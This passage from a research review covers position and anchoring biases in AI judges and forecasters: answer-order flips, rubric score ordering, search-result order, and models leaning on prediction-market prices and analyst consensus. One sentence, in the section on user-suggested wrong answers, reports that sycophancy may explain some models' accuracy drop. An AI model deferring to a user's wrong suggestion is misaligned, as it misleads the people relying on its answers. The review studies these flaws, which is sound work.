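In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues showed that, with ChatGPT as the judge, they could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 queries just by changing the order of the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong position bias in every judge tested, and most favoured the first answer.

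The standard test shows a judge the same pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If the winner changes, that is a position flip. When only one answer is correct, a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that swapping the answers therefore doesn't in itself make the judge less accurate. But across both orders, the judge is right about the flipped pairs only half the time, which is no better than chance.

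Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, describe position bias with two measures. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Preference fairness shows which way the other pairs lean, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to 1 for a judge that always picks the second. When the judge has only two options, their formula simplifies to a subtraction:

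preference fairness = share of pairs where the judge picked second place both times − share where it picked first place both times

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The same answer wins both times in 80 pairs, the judge picks the answer shown second both times in 15, and it picks the answer shown first both times in 5. Its consistency is 0.80 and its fairness is 0.10. If the 20 inconsistent pairs had split evenly between the two positions, its consistency would still be 0.80, but its fairness would be 0.

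Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software-development benchmark. They paired each model's answers with Vicuna-13B's on MT-Bench and with a human's on DevBench. The table shows six of the judges, all now old.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
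| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Random variation explains only some of the flips. Shi and colleagues also gave each judge the same prompts three times, and GPT-4 returned its most common verdict 97% of the time on MT-Bench. At that rate, repeating a prompt would change the winner about 6% of the time, whereas swapping the answers changed it 18% of the time.

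A judge's preferred position can depend on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no overall preference on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench, where GPT-4 favoured the first. A correction that assumed a fixed preference for one position could therefore make some verdicts worse.

Adding a third answer made the judges less consistent. When they picked the best of three, with each answer appearing once in each position, consistency on MT-Bench fell from 0.76 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some drop is unavoidable because three verdicts have to agree instead of two.

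### Close pairs and random slips

Position should matter most when two answers are about equally good, because their quality gives the judge little reason to prefer either. Shi and colleagues did find that judges were more consistent when the gap in quality between two models was larger. Prompt length made little difference.

However, part of the pattern comes from how they measured the gap. They took the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and counted each flipped pair as half a win. Suppose a model wins 80 of 100 comparisons and loses 20, with no flips. Its win rate is 80% and the gap is 30 points. If 40 pairs flip and the model wins 48 of the other 60, it still wins 80% of the pairs that didn't flip, but its win rate falls to 68% and the gap to 18 points. Flips therefore make the models look more alike, even if their quality hasn't changed.

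Other evidence supports this conclusion. According to Shi and colleagues, Wang's team found fewer conflicting verdicts when the two answers' scores were further apart. A better test would measure the quality gap with human ratings, which a judge's changes of verdict can't affect.

A swap test may miss position bias if it uses only pairs in which one answer is clearly better. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own test, which compared answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Its main comparisons always showed the reference answer first, so any preference for a position would have shifted the win rates.

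The flip rate alone often can't distinguish position bias from random slips. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares two simple kinds of judge. One has a real preference and picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time. The other ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q. If their choices are independent, they flip at these rates:

flip rate from random slips = 2p(1 − p)

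flip rate from following position = q² + (1 − q)²

Random slips alone can't produce a flip rate above 50%, and pure position-following can't produce one below 50%. A flip rate of 70% therefore points to position bias, while one of 20% could come from random slips, a mild position bias or both. The judges in the study picked the first answer 77.8% of the time overall. Under the model of pure position-following, Gemma did so about 88% of the time, which implies flips on 79% of pairs.

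The study was looking for judges that favour particular families of models, such as those from one developer. Gemma disagreed with a balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, which could be mistaken for extreme favouritism, but it was mostly choosing answers by their position.

### How large is the effect in 2026?

The strongest general-purpose judges now show very little overall preference for either position on ordinary pairs of answers, but position still has a large effect for some judges and tasks. The broadest measurements come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. The study showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%, ignoring the direction.

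On MT-Bench, this bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and 0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the high end, it was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen3-8B, so one position won about 69% of Qwen3-8B's comparisons. The median was about 0.03 for the ten models in the study's frontier tier and 0.05 for the other eleven.

Newer models aren't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o, which was released almost two years earlier. Norman and colleagues had expected GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to stay below 0.05 because they are reasoning models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning, so these figures don't show how the models judge when they reason first.

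A judge can also have a low overall bias but flip often, if its flips go in both directions. Norman and colleagues counted flips for 16 judges and found a median rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench and Llama-3.3-70B's from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder questions. These rates are mostly lower than the 25% to 50% that Norman and colleagues cite from earlier studies, though the judges and questions differ.

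Small differences between the judges may not mean much, because some of the figures are inconsistent. In a test without ties, Llama-3.3-70B's bias of 0.057 on MT-Bench would require it to flip its verdict on at least 11.4% of pairs, but its measured flip rate there was 7.7%. Ties or different samples could explain the mismatch.

Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen3-8B had both the highest test–retest reliability in the study (0.992, where 1 is perfect agreement) and the largest position bias.

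Later in the year, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compared language-model judges released in 2026 with eight typed decision models, which return a choice without an explanation and cost about 1/37 as much. Only the typed decision models had a position bias, and all eight of them did. Six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when asked again, compared with 91% to 98% for the language models, so the more repeatable judges were again more biased.

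A judge with almost no overall preference for the first or second answer can still change its verdicts when the order changes. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairs of political statements from two studies. In one study it favoured the second statement by 3.6 points on the probability scale, and in the other it had almost no overall preference. Swapping the statements changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. Repeating identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4%.

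The same judge can also look nearly unbiased on one task and heavily biased on another. Norman and colleagues measured a modest bias of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. But when the model compared summaries for *BayesJudge*, swapping their order changed its verdict on 908 pairs. In 794 of those it picked whichever summary came second, and in only one did it pick whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini also leaned toward the second summary, by 273 pairs to 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller study, it instead favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Users therefore need to test a judge for bias on the kind of pairs it will judge.

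### The order of scores and criteria in a rubric

Position bias can affect pointwise grading even though the judge sees only one answer, because the judge still has to choose a score from a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats that choice as a multiple-choice question. Six open-weight judges graded stories, summaries and chatbot answers from 1 to 5, using a rubric that described each score. They graded each item ten times, with the five descriptions in a different order each time. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever grades it gave.

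The table shows how often three of the judges chose the first and last places when they graded summaries.

| Judge | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

Most rubrics list the scores from 1 to 5, so a judge that favours the last option would tend to grade too generously. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 would make the same judge too strict.

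A finer scale does not necessarily reduce the bias. The researchers repeated the test with two, three, five and nine possible scores, and measured the bias from 0 (none) to 1. For Gemma-3-27B, it was 0.17 with two scores, 0.07 with three, 0.11 with five and 0.22 with nine. Five of the six judges had the least bias with three or five scores.

The order of the criteria also affects scores when a judge rates several in one reply. The six judges rated stories on six criteria, such as empathy and surprise, and summaries on four. The researchers rotated the criteria so that each one appeared equally often in each position. Position significantly affected the score in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and task. The largest single gap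 was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on one of the criteria for summaries.

The cause may be the influence of earlier scores, because moving a criterion down the list also changes which scores come before it. The experiment doesn't separate this influence from the effect of position.

The order of the score descriptions can also change which answer ranks first. The researchers ranked four answers to each prompt once by their scores from one fixed order and once by their average scores across the ten balanced orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even with gpt-oss-120B, which had the weakest position bias, it differed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

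Some of these changes may be due more to ties than to bias. At a temperature of 0, a judge given one fixed order produces nearly the same whole-number score every time, so several of the four answers can easily tie. Averaging over ten orders produces fractional scores, which break such ties. Comparing the rankings from two fixed orders would show more directly how often the order alone changes the winner. Anyone who uses a judge to choose among several answers, or to reward a model in training, will still get different results depending on how the rubric is arranged.

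### Score labels and reference answers

A second rubric study, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), began with a problem in a working system, a judge that graded a financial advice assistant. Adding one example of a 4-point response to the judge's prompt shifted its grades for unrelated responses.

They then tested five judges on four datasets containing 5,421 responses in total. The standard prompt listed the scores from 1 to 5 and gave no reference answer. Other versions listed the scores in descending or random order, replaced the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v), or added a reference answer with a score attached. The table shows the percentage of grades that each change altered on BiGGen Bench, the largest dataset.

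| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in descending order | 24% | 24% | 29% | 46% | 31% |
| Scores in random order | 23% | 31% | 26% | 35% | 28% |
| Letters instead of digits | 18% | 20% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Roman numerals instead of digits | 17% | 20% | 29% | 33% | 22% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 | 46% | 39% | 38% | 36% | 35% |

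Most changes caused by order or labels were small. When descending order altered one of GPT-4o's grades, the grade moved by an average of 1.2 points. Some grades might have changed anyway, because the judges wrote feedback before scoring, and differences in that feedback could affect the grade. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to limit this, but they did not report how often the standard prompt gave a different grade when repeated.

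The altered grades were not necessarily worse. Putting the scores in descending order changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's grades on BiGGen Bench, yet the correlation between its grades and those of human annotators rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.52. On FLASK, another dataset with human grades, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.49. GPT-4o agreed slightly better with humans on BiGGen Bench when the scores were in random order (0.59 instead of 0.57). The usual ascending order is therefore not clearly more accurate than the others, although changing the order can still move an individual answer from a pass to a fail even when the correlation for the whole dataset is stable.

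Reference answers are different because they contain evidence. A good answer to the same question can help a judge spot what another answer missed. Adding a reference with a score of 5 changed many grades, but it also brought the judges' grades closer to human grades than lower-scored references or no reference did. Many of the changes were therefore probably corrections.

References with scores from 1 to 4 caused a more worrying shift. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to score the same answer differently depending on the reference, giving it a score close to the reference's. This resembles anchoring, but Li and colleagues used a different reference text for each score and had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write weaker texts for the lower scores. The judges could have been responding to the number, the quality of the text, or both. Attaching different scores to the same reference text would show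 how much of the shift comes from the number.

### Search results in a different order

A judge or forecaster that searches for its own evidence may stop before seeing all of it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on fictional events, so the models couldn't know the answers from training. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The correct answer was Ines Ashdown, but some documents named Maren Morrow.

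For each of 200 such questions, the model's first search returned a page with three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one unrelated. The researchers ran each question twice, swapping the right-answer and wrong-answer documents. The page showed only titles and nine-word previews, so the model had to open a document to read the rest. Each search or opened document used one of the model's three calls. After the first search, it could open both relevant documents, but then it had no calls left to look for more evidence.

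In a separate version without search, the prompt contained the full text of all five relevant documents, with either a right or a wrong one first. The first two columns of figures show how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer when a wrong document came first. The last two columns cover only the searches where the wrong document came first. They show how often the model gave the wrong answer when it opened the right document and when it didn't.

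| Model | Increase during search | Increase with all evidence supplied | Wrong after opening the right document | Wrong without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 12% of 175 | 100% of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 16% of 190 | 100% of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 34% of 165 | 51% of 35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 0% of 58 | 43% of 142 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% of 198 | 100% of 2 |
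| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 69% of 193 | 29% of 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 22% of 159 | 100% of 41 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 4% of 192 | 100% of 8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 66% of 181 | 100% of 19 |

During search, order had a clear effect on all nine of these models. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer about 69% of the time when the wrong document came first and about 3% of the time when the right document did. When the models had all the evidence, Xiao and Yu detected an effect only for Qwen3-Next.

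The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that its result is unreliable. It gave no response to 40 of the 200 questions when the wrong document came first and to 34 when the right document came first. Across the 135 questions it answered in both orders, the increase was 9.6 points. Depending on the missing responses, the true figure for all 200 questions could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 points, so even the direction is unknown.

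The models went wrong at different stages. Claude Opus 5 often stopped before opening the right document. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened that document, but gave it in 43% of the 142 where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always opened the right document and still gave the wrong answer 69% of the time. Making the models read more of the first page might therefore help Opus 5 but would do little for Sol. The benefit to Opus 5 is uncertain because it chose when to keep reading, and the questions where it did may have differed from the rest. The previews also often showed a candidate's first name, so a model could know of the right answer without opening the document.

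The model's errors after opening both documents are less serious than they seem, because it had one document for each answer and no calls left. The order of the results may simply have broken this tie. The full collection had three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one, but only the version without search showed the model this majority. Xiao and Yu accept that the two versions differ in the evidence available and don't attribute the contrast to searching alone. Supplying only the two first-page documents in full, in either order, would show whether tied evidence is enough to produce the effect.

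When the evidence is tied, declining to choose is reasonable, and several models often did so. GLM-5 declined in 89% of its searches, which largely explains why its effect was the smallest. When the wrong document came first, it chose an answer only about 17 times, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. A model can therefore have a low figure in the first column because it often declined to choose, even if the order affected the answers it did give.

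When all the evidence is supplied, counting only wrong answers may also hide an order effect. GLM-5 gave 60 correct answers out of 200 when a wrong document came first and 73 when a right document came first. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 125 and 141. When the models didn't answer correctly, they mostly declined to choose rather than giving the wrong answer, so the main measure, which counts only wrong answers, hardly changed.

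The size of the effect also depended on how the search tool worked. An early version let models exceed the three-call limit by making several calls at once, and it inserted a document at the top of the page instead of swapping two documents. From that version to the final one, the effect rose from 7.0 to 26.0 points for Claude Opus 5 and fell from 28.0 to 7.6 points for GLM-5. The effect was positive for every model in both versions, but the ranking of the models could easily change in a different search system.

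An anchor before the first search can affect which documents a model finds. In another set of questions, the user suggested a wrong answer, expressed some doubt and asked the model to check. The models had eight calls, and the collection had three documents for each answer. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the models found less of the evidence against the wrong answer. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing, and the keyword search returned documents that matched that name.

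Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found the opposing evidence about as often as before, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Because the wrong answer came from the user, sycophancy could explain some of the drop in the models that lost accuracy.

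## Do AI forecasters lean on prices, consensus and their own first number?

A forecaster that searches the web finds other people's forecasts as well as evidence. A prediction-market price is often the most useful of these forecasts, because traders can profit by acting quickly on news. After Elon Musk announced on 27 June 2025 that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, a prediction market's implied probability of a release before the end of the year jumped to 95–99%. Someone who had missed the announcement could have learned most of what mattered from the price.

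A market price is an unusual anchor because moving toward it usually improves a forecast. Moving toward the price also makes it harder to tell whether the forecaster knows anything that traders don't. A model that copied every price would match the market's Brier score without any forecasting skill, and it would have no forecast for a question without a market.

Without a price or a search tool, models forecast only slightly better than the base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the forecast for every question scored 0.216. Some of the models' advantage may come from memory, since the training data of one of the four, Claude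 Sonnet 4.6, ran to January 2026.

### How closely do models follow a price they can see?

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news and current prices from the prediction market Kalshi. A separate search agent collects the news, so differences between forecasts come from how the models use it. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on market data alone. The published results cover 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sport.

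The price alone had a Brier score of 0.187. Of 23 model configurations, only GPT-5 at high reasoning effort beat it, with 0.184, and the 95% margin on both scores was 0.006. The other 22, all now old, would have done at least as well by repeating the price. Grok 4 scored 0.189, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.194 and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.219.

Yang and colleagues plotted the models' probabilities against the prices, and most models stayed close to the market. The paper reports no slope, so it is unclear how far a forecast would have moved if the price had been different. Agreement alone doesn't show that a model used the price. Before one football match, the market gave Real Madrid a 74% chance of winning, while GPT-4o gave 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 79%. The news articles supplied to both models included betting odds and experts' predictions, so the models could have reached similar probabilities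 without using the price. Measuring the price's influence would require changing the price and keeping everything else the same.

The models also tended to give lower probabilities than the market when it priced an outcome close to 100%, Llama 4 Scout most of all. The plots include only outcomes that happened, which makes this caution look worse than it is. Suppose outcomes priced at 0.95 happen 95% of the time. A model that answers 0.85 does worse than the price when the outcome happens, but better in the 5% of cases when it doesn't. Its average Brier score is 0.0575, compared with 0.0475 for the price. The plots also can't show whether the models are equally cautious near 0, because they omit the outcomes that didn't happen.

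Yang and colleagues attribute the caution to the news articles, but the plots don't compare forecasts made with and without news. The caution could equally come from a general tendency to hedge, or from a model averaging the price with its own less certain estimate.

In a smaller test with 100 events, the models' access to prices and news varied. Forecasts were best with both and worst with neither. Forecasts made with prices alone were nearly as good on average as those made with both, but the results varied more between models.

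How much a model should rely on the market price also depends on how soon the question will settle. Several models were more accurate than the market far in advance, but the market became more accurate in the last hours because its prices reflected news faster. Yang and colleagues therefore left out forecasts made within three hours of the result.

### What does a forecast add to the price?

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater with and without prices. In the full system, ten agents search for news and forecast separately, and a supervising agent looks for evidence to settle their disagreements. A final step moves the probability away from 0.5 to counteract hedging.

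The table shows Brier scores on the 76 prediction-market questions in the ForecastBench benchmark. When a prompt did not include the market price, the researchers blocked the largest prediction-market sites so the system couldn't look it up.

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Price alone | – | 0.096 |

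Providing the price improved the forecasts in both rows. But the model without search scored 0.103 with the price in its prompt, worse than the 0.096 for the price alone, so its adjustments made the forecasts less accurate. An earlier system, the best overall in the ForecastBench team's own tests, also did worse than the price it was given, scoring 0.109 on these questions. A weak forecaster can therefore score well on a benchmark that provides prices to every system.

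Alur and colleagues tested what the forecasts added to the market price by finding the weighted average of the two, with both weights between 0 and 1, that gave the best Brier score. They did this for the ForecastBench questions and for MarketLiquid, a harder set of 1,610 questions made by taking 322 heavily traded markets at five dates each.

| Questions | Forecast's score | Price's score | Combined score | Forecast's weight (95% interval) |
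|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| MarketLiquid | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |

The forecast given a weight of 0.87 may not be independent of the price. It scored 0.075, the same as the version that saw the price in the previous experiment, while the version that didn't see it scored 0.085. If the forecast already reflected the price, it would be correct to give the price little extra weight, but that wouldn't show that the forecaster could do without the price. The interval is also very wide.

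The MarketLiquid result is more informative. The forecast was less accurate than the price, yet it earned a third of the weight and improved the combination. This follows from the definition of the Brier score. If the forecast has weight w, then:

combined score = w × forecast's score + (1 − w) × price's score − w(1 − w) × average squared gap between forecast and price

The last term is the amount by which disagreement between the forecast and the price improves the combined score. On MarketLiquid, the weighted average of the two separate scores is about 0.116, and the combination scored 0.106. The difference implies a typical gap of about 21 percentage points between forecast and price. The gap was about 23 points in a test on live markets, where the system definitely had no access to prices. On the 64 live markets that closed during the test, the system scored 0.100 and the price 0.111,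 but 64 markets are too few to show which is more accurate.

### Counting the price twice

If a forecast has already moved toward the price, averaging it with the price counts the price twice. Suppose a forecaster who hasn't seen the price says 0.80 and the price is 0.60. A simple average gives 0.70. If seeing the price first pulls the forecast down to 0.65, the average is 0.625. This is equivalent to weighting the original forecast at 12.5% and the price at 87.5%, instead of 50% each.

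In general, if a forecast has already moved a fraction a of the way to the price, and someone then gives the price a weight of m, the price's true weight is:

total weight on the price = m + (1 − m) × a

In the example, the forecast moved three quarters of the way to the price and m is one half, so the total weight on the price is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. Recovering the intended combined forecast of 0.70 would require a weight of 2 on the forecast and −1 on the price, which is impossible for a method that keeps both weights between 0 and 1. It would also require knowing how far the forecast had moved.

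The loss in accuracy depends on how good the price is. Suppose the forecast and price in the example are equally accurate on average and always 20 points apart. Averaging them with equal weights would improve the Brier score by 0.010, but with 87.5% of the weight on the price, the improvement would be only about 0.004. On MarketLiquid, the price should get two thirds of the weight anyway, so the loss would be smaller. If every forecast there had first moved halfway to the price, combining the two with those same weights would give a Brier score of about 0.107 instead of 0.106.

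Moving halfway to the market price would have improved the forecaster's own score from 0.126 to about 0.107, better than the market's 0.111, without any new insight into the events. Anyone who judged forecasters by accuracy alone would prefer the anchored one, even though it is slightly less useful in combination with the price.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast from a group of people. Both models became more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still, so the models had not given the human number the best weight. Both models are old, and current ones may combine such numbers better.

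### Treating the price as a baseline to test

A prompt can specify how a model should use a price instead of leaving that to the model. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 856 Kalshi contracts about whether a company would mention a particular word in its next earnings call. GPT-5.1 made each forecast using information from at least seven days before the call. Depending on the condition, it received up to 100 news items, the transcript of the previous quarter's call, both or neither.

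In one condition, the prompt listed the price alongside the other material. In another, the prompt presented the price as a starting estimate, with instructions to revise it if the evidence justified a change. The researchers also combined forecasts from the second condition with the price, giving the price 70% of the weight.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No news or transcript | 0.264 |
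| News | 0.237 |
| Previous transcript | 0.204 |
| News and transcript | 0.199 |
| News and transcript, price listed with them | 0.167 |
| News and transcript, price as a starting estimate | 0.147 |
| Price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% price, 30% forecast that started from the price | 0.139 |

Telling the model to start from the price improved its score from 0.167 to 0.147. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's reasoning about the price. But the price alone was more accurate than either forecast, so the model could also have improved just by staying closer to it.

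Combining the forecast with the price gave a score only 0.001 better than the price alone, too little to show that the model added anything. Judging from the scores, forecasts that started from the price typically ended up about 12 points away from it, so the combination had less disagreement to benefit from than in the AIA Forecaster's tests. The combination also counts the price twice, because the forecast already reflects it. If the model had moved halfway from its own view to the price, a nominal 70% weight on the price would really be 85%.

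An independent forecast might have done just as well. The forecast from news and transcript alone scored 0.199, much worse than the price. But a weighted average of 10% that forecast and 90% price would have matched the best result in the table if the two typically differed by about 28 points, which is plausible for a forecast made without seeing the price.

In 70 contracts, the price and the model's forecast that started from it were on opposite sides of 50%. The price was closer to the outcome in 42 of them. The model was closer in 22 of the 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only 1 of the 14 where it was above 70%. This fits the idea that a model has more room to improve on an uncertain price, but the groups are small.

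### Prices in training

A model could also lean on market prices that never appear in its prompt, if its developers trained it to predict them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market predictions will struggle to beat the market, and recommends training on actual outcomes as well. It describes an earlier method that combined the two. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, the method counted any forecast between 60% and 75% as correct. This rewards the model for moving from the price toward the outcome, but not for moving far. Forecasts from a model trained on market prices may therefore not be independent of the market, even if the price is hidden when the model makes them.

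### Adjusting from analysts' consensus

Company earnings have a similar public anchor, the average forecast of professional analysts. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, had 13 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters read companies' quarterly reports and forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. In one version, the models gave their forecasts directly. In the other, they gave an adjustment to the analysts' average and were instructed to keep it close to zero unless the report contained strong evidence.

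Both prompts included the analysts' average, so the comparison shows the effect of having to answer as an adjustment to that average, not the effect of seeing it. Requiring an adjustment raised the share of forecasts that fell between the analysts' lowest and highest from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also raised the average error against actual earnings by 10.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that the forecasts became more like the analysts' but less accurate.

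The increase in the average error is hard to interpret. The prompt let the models adjust the analysts' average forecast by at most 3 in either direction. If the models stayed within that limit, and the error and the limit are both in dollars per share, the analysts' forecasts must have missed actual earnings by at least $7.80 on average. That is implausibly large for ordinary quarterly earnings, so a small number of extreme or wrongly scaled records may account for most of it. On such records, a model free to ignore the analysts' forecast would have a large advantage.

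Two other measures are less sensitive to extreme records. The share of forecasts that beat the median analyst rose by 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance. The share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points, but some of that fall is expected, because forecasts closer to the middle of the group are less likely to be far off and also less likely to beat every analyst. For a typical company, answering as an adjustment seems to have made little difference to accuracy.

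The models differed more when they shared the consensus as an anchor. Each model's average position among the analysts was between the 37th and 49th percentile when it forecast directly, and between the 30th and 75th when it adjusted from the consensus.

Wang and colleagues did test adding analysts' expectations to the prompt, but on a different task, in which models ranked companies by how their shares would react to the report. This barely changed how well the rankings matched actual returns, which is unsurprising because traders already knew these expectations and share prices would have reflected them.

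Past figures can be useful anchors when a model doesn't know the usual size of a quantity. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate 30 traders reacting to each of 293 European Central Bank press conferences, and used the spread of their interest-rate forecasts to predict market volatility. Without past figures, the spread correlated at about 0.5 with actual volatility for medium- and long-term rates. Adding the volatility before and after the three previous conferences reduced the predictions' bias and average error.

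### Does a model revise its own forecast enough?

A forecaster that follows a question for weeks has its own earlier forecast to start from. Suppose it begins at 0.60 and reads a report that would be twice as likely to appear if the event were going to happen than if it were not. The odds double from 1.5 to 3, so the new probability should be 0.75. If the forecaster moved only to 0.65, it would have revised too little.

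Nobody knows exactly how strong the evidence in real news is, so researchers need another standard for judging how a model revises its forecast. The EvolveCast benchmark, from *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), gives models information from after their training data ends and compares the direction and size of their revisions with changes in the combined human forecast. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) summarises EvolveCast's finding as conservative and inconsistent updating.

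An AI forecaster that revises its forecasts less than a human crowd does isn't necessarily making an error, because crowds can overreact. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that expert forecasters tend to make smaller but more frequent revisions than other people. It also cites evidence that ordinary forecasters favour multiples of 10%, while the best use single percentage points. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10% may not record a small but justified change.

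The starting point also limits how far a forecast can move. A forecast of 0.90 can rise by at most 0.10, while one of 0.50 can rise by up to 0.50. A good forecaster that starts close to the truth has less to correct, so it may look more stubborn than a poor one. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* concludes that the size of a model's revisions does not by itself measure how well it revises.

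Another approach is to test whether revisions are predictable. A rational forecaster at 0.70 may later revise that number, but the direction shouldn't be predictable, because the forecast should already account for any foreseeable change. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this principle to look for entrenched beliefs on questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus. If forecasts above 0.5 usually rise further and those below usually fall, the model may be interpreting new evidence to fit its first answer. But hedging can produce the same pattern. If a model first gives 0.60 when the evidence supports 0.85, its forecast will also tend to rise later, but as a correction.

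Revisions can also combine new evidence with a new anchor. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) records an agent's probabilities as it researches a question, and the last is generally more accurate than the first. Asked whether a price would reach $188 in a particular week, the agent began at 0.98 because it had found a reported high of $189.33. It then questioned whether that high counted, and also saw a market price that favoured "no". Its probability fell to 0.58 and then to 0.45. On another question, it found new evidence and a high market price for "yes", explicitly used the price, and rose to 0.95, and the event happened. The first forecast of 0.98 didn't prevent a large revision, but the records don't show how much of either change came from the market price.

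Reading several earlier forecasts doesn't guarantee that a model will produce a better one. Alur and colleagues had a model read ten forecasts of the same question, with their reasoning, and produce a final probability. Its Brier score was 0.117 (lower is better), while averaging the ten forecasts scored 0.114. The model tended to give too much weight to outliers. It beat the average, with 0.113, only when it could search for evidence to settle the disagreements. Alur and colleagues also list over-anchoring on a wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past) as one reason individual runs were unreliable, but they don't measure how often this happened.

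None of these studies isolates the effect of a model's first number. That would require giving a model the same evidence with and without having it state a forecast first, then comparing its final probabilities. Comparisons with human forecasters can't isolate this effect, because a model may react weakly to news whether or not it has already stated a forecast.

### What about numbers that carry no information?

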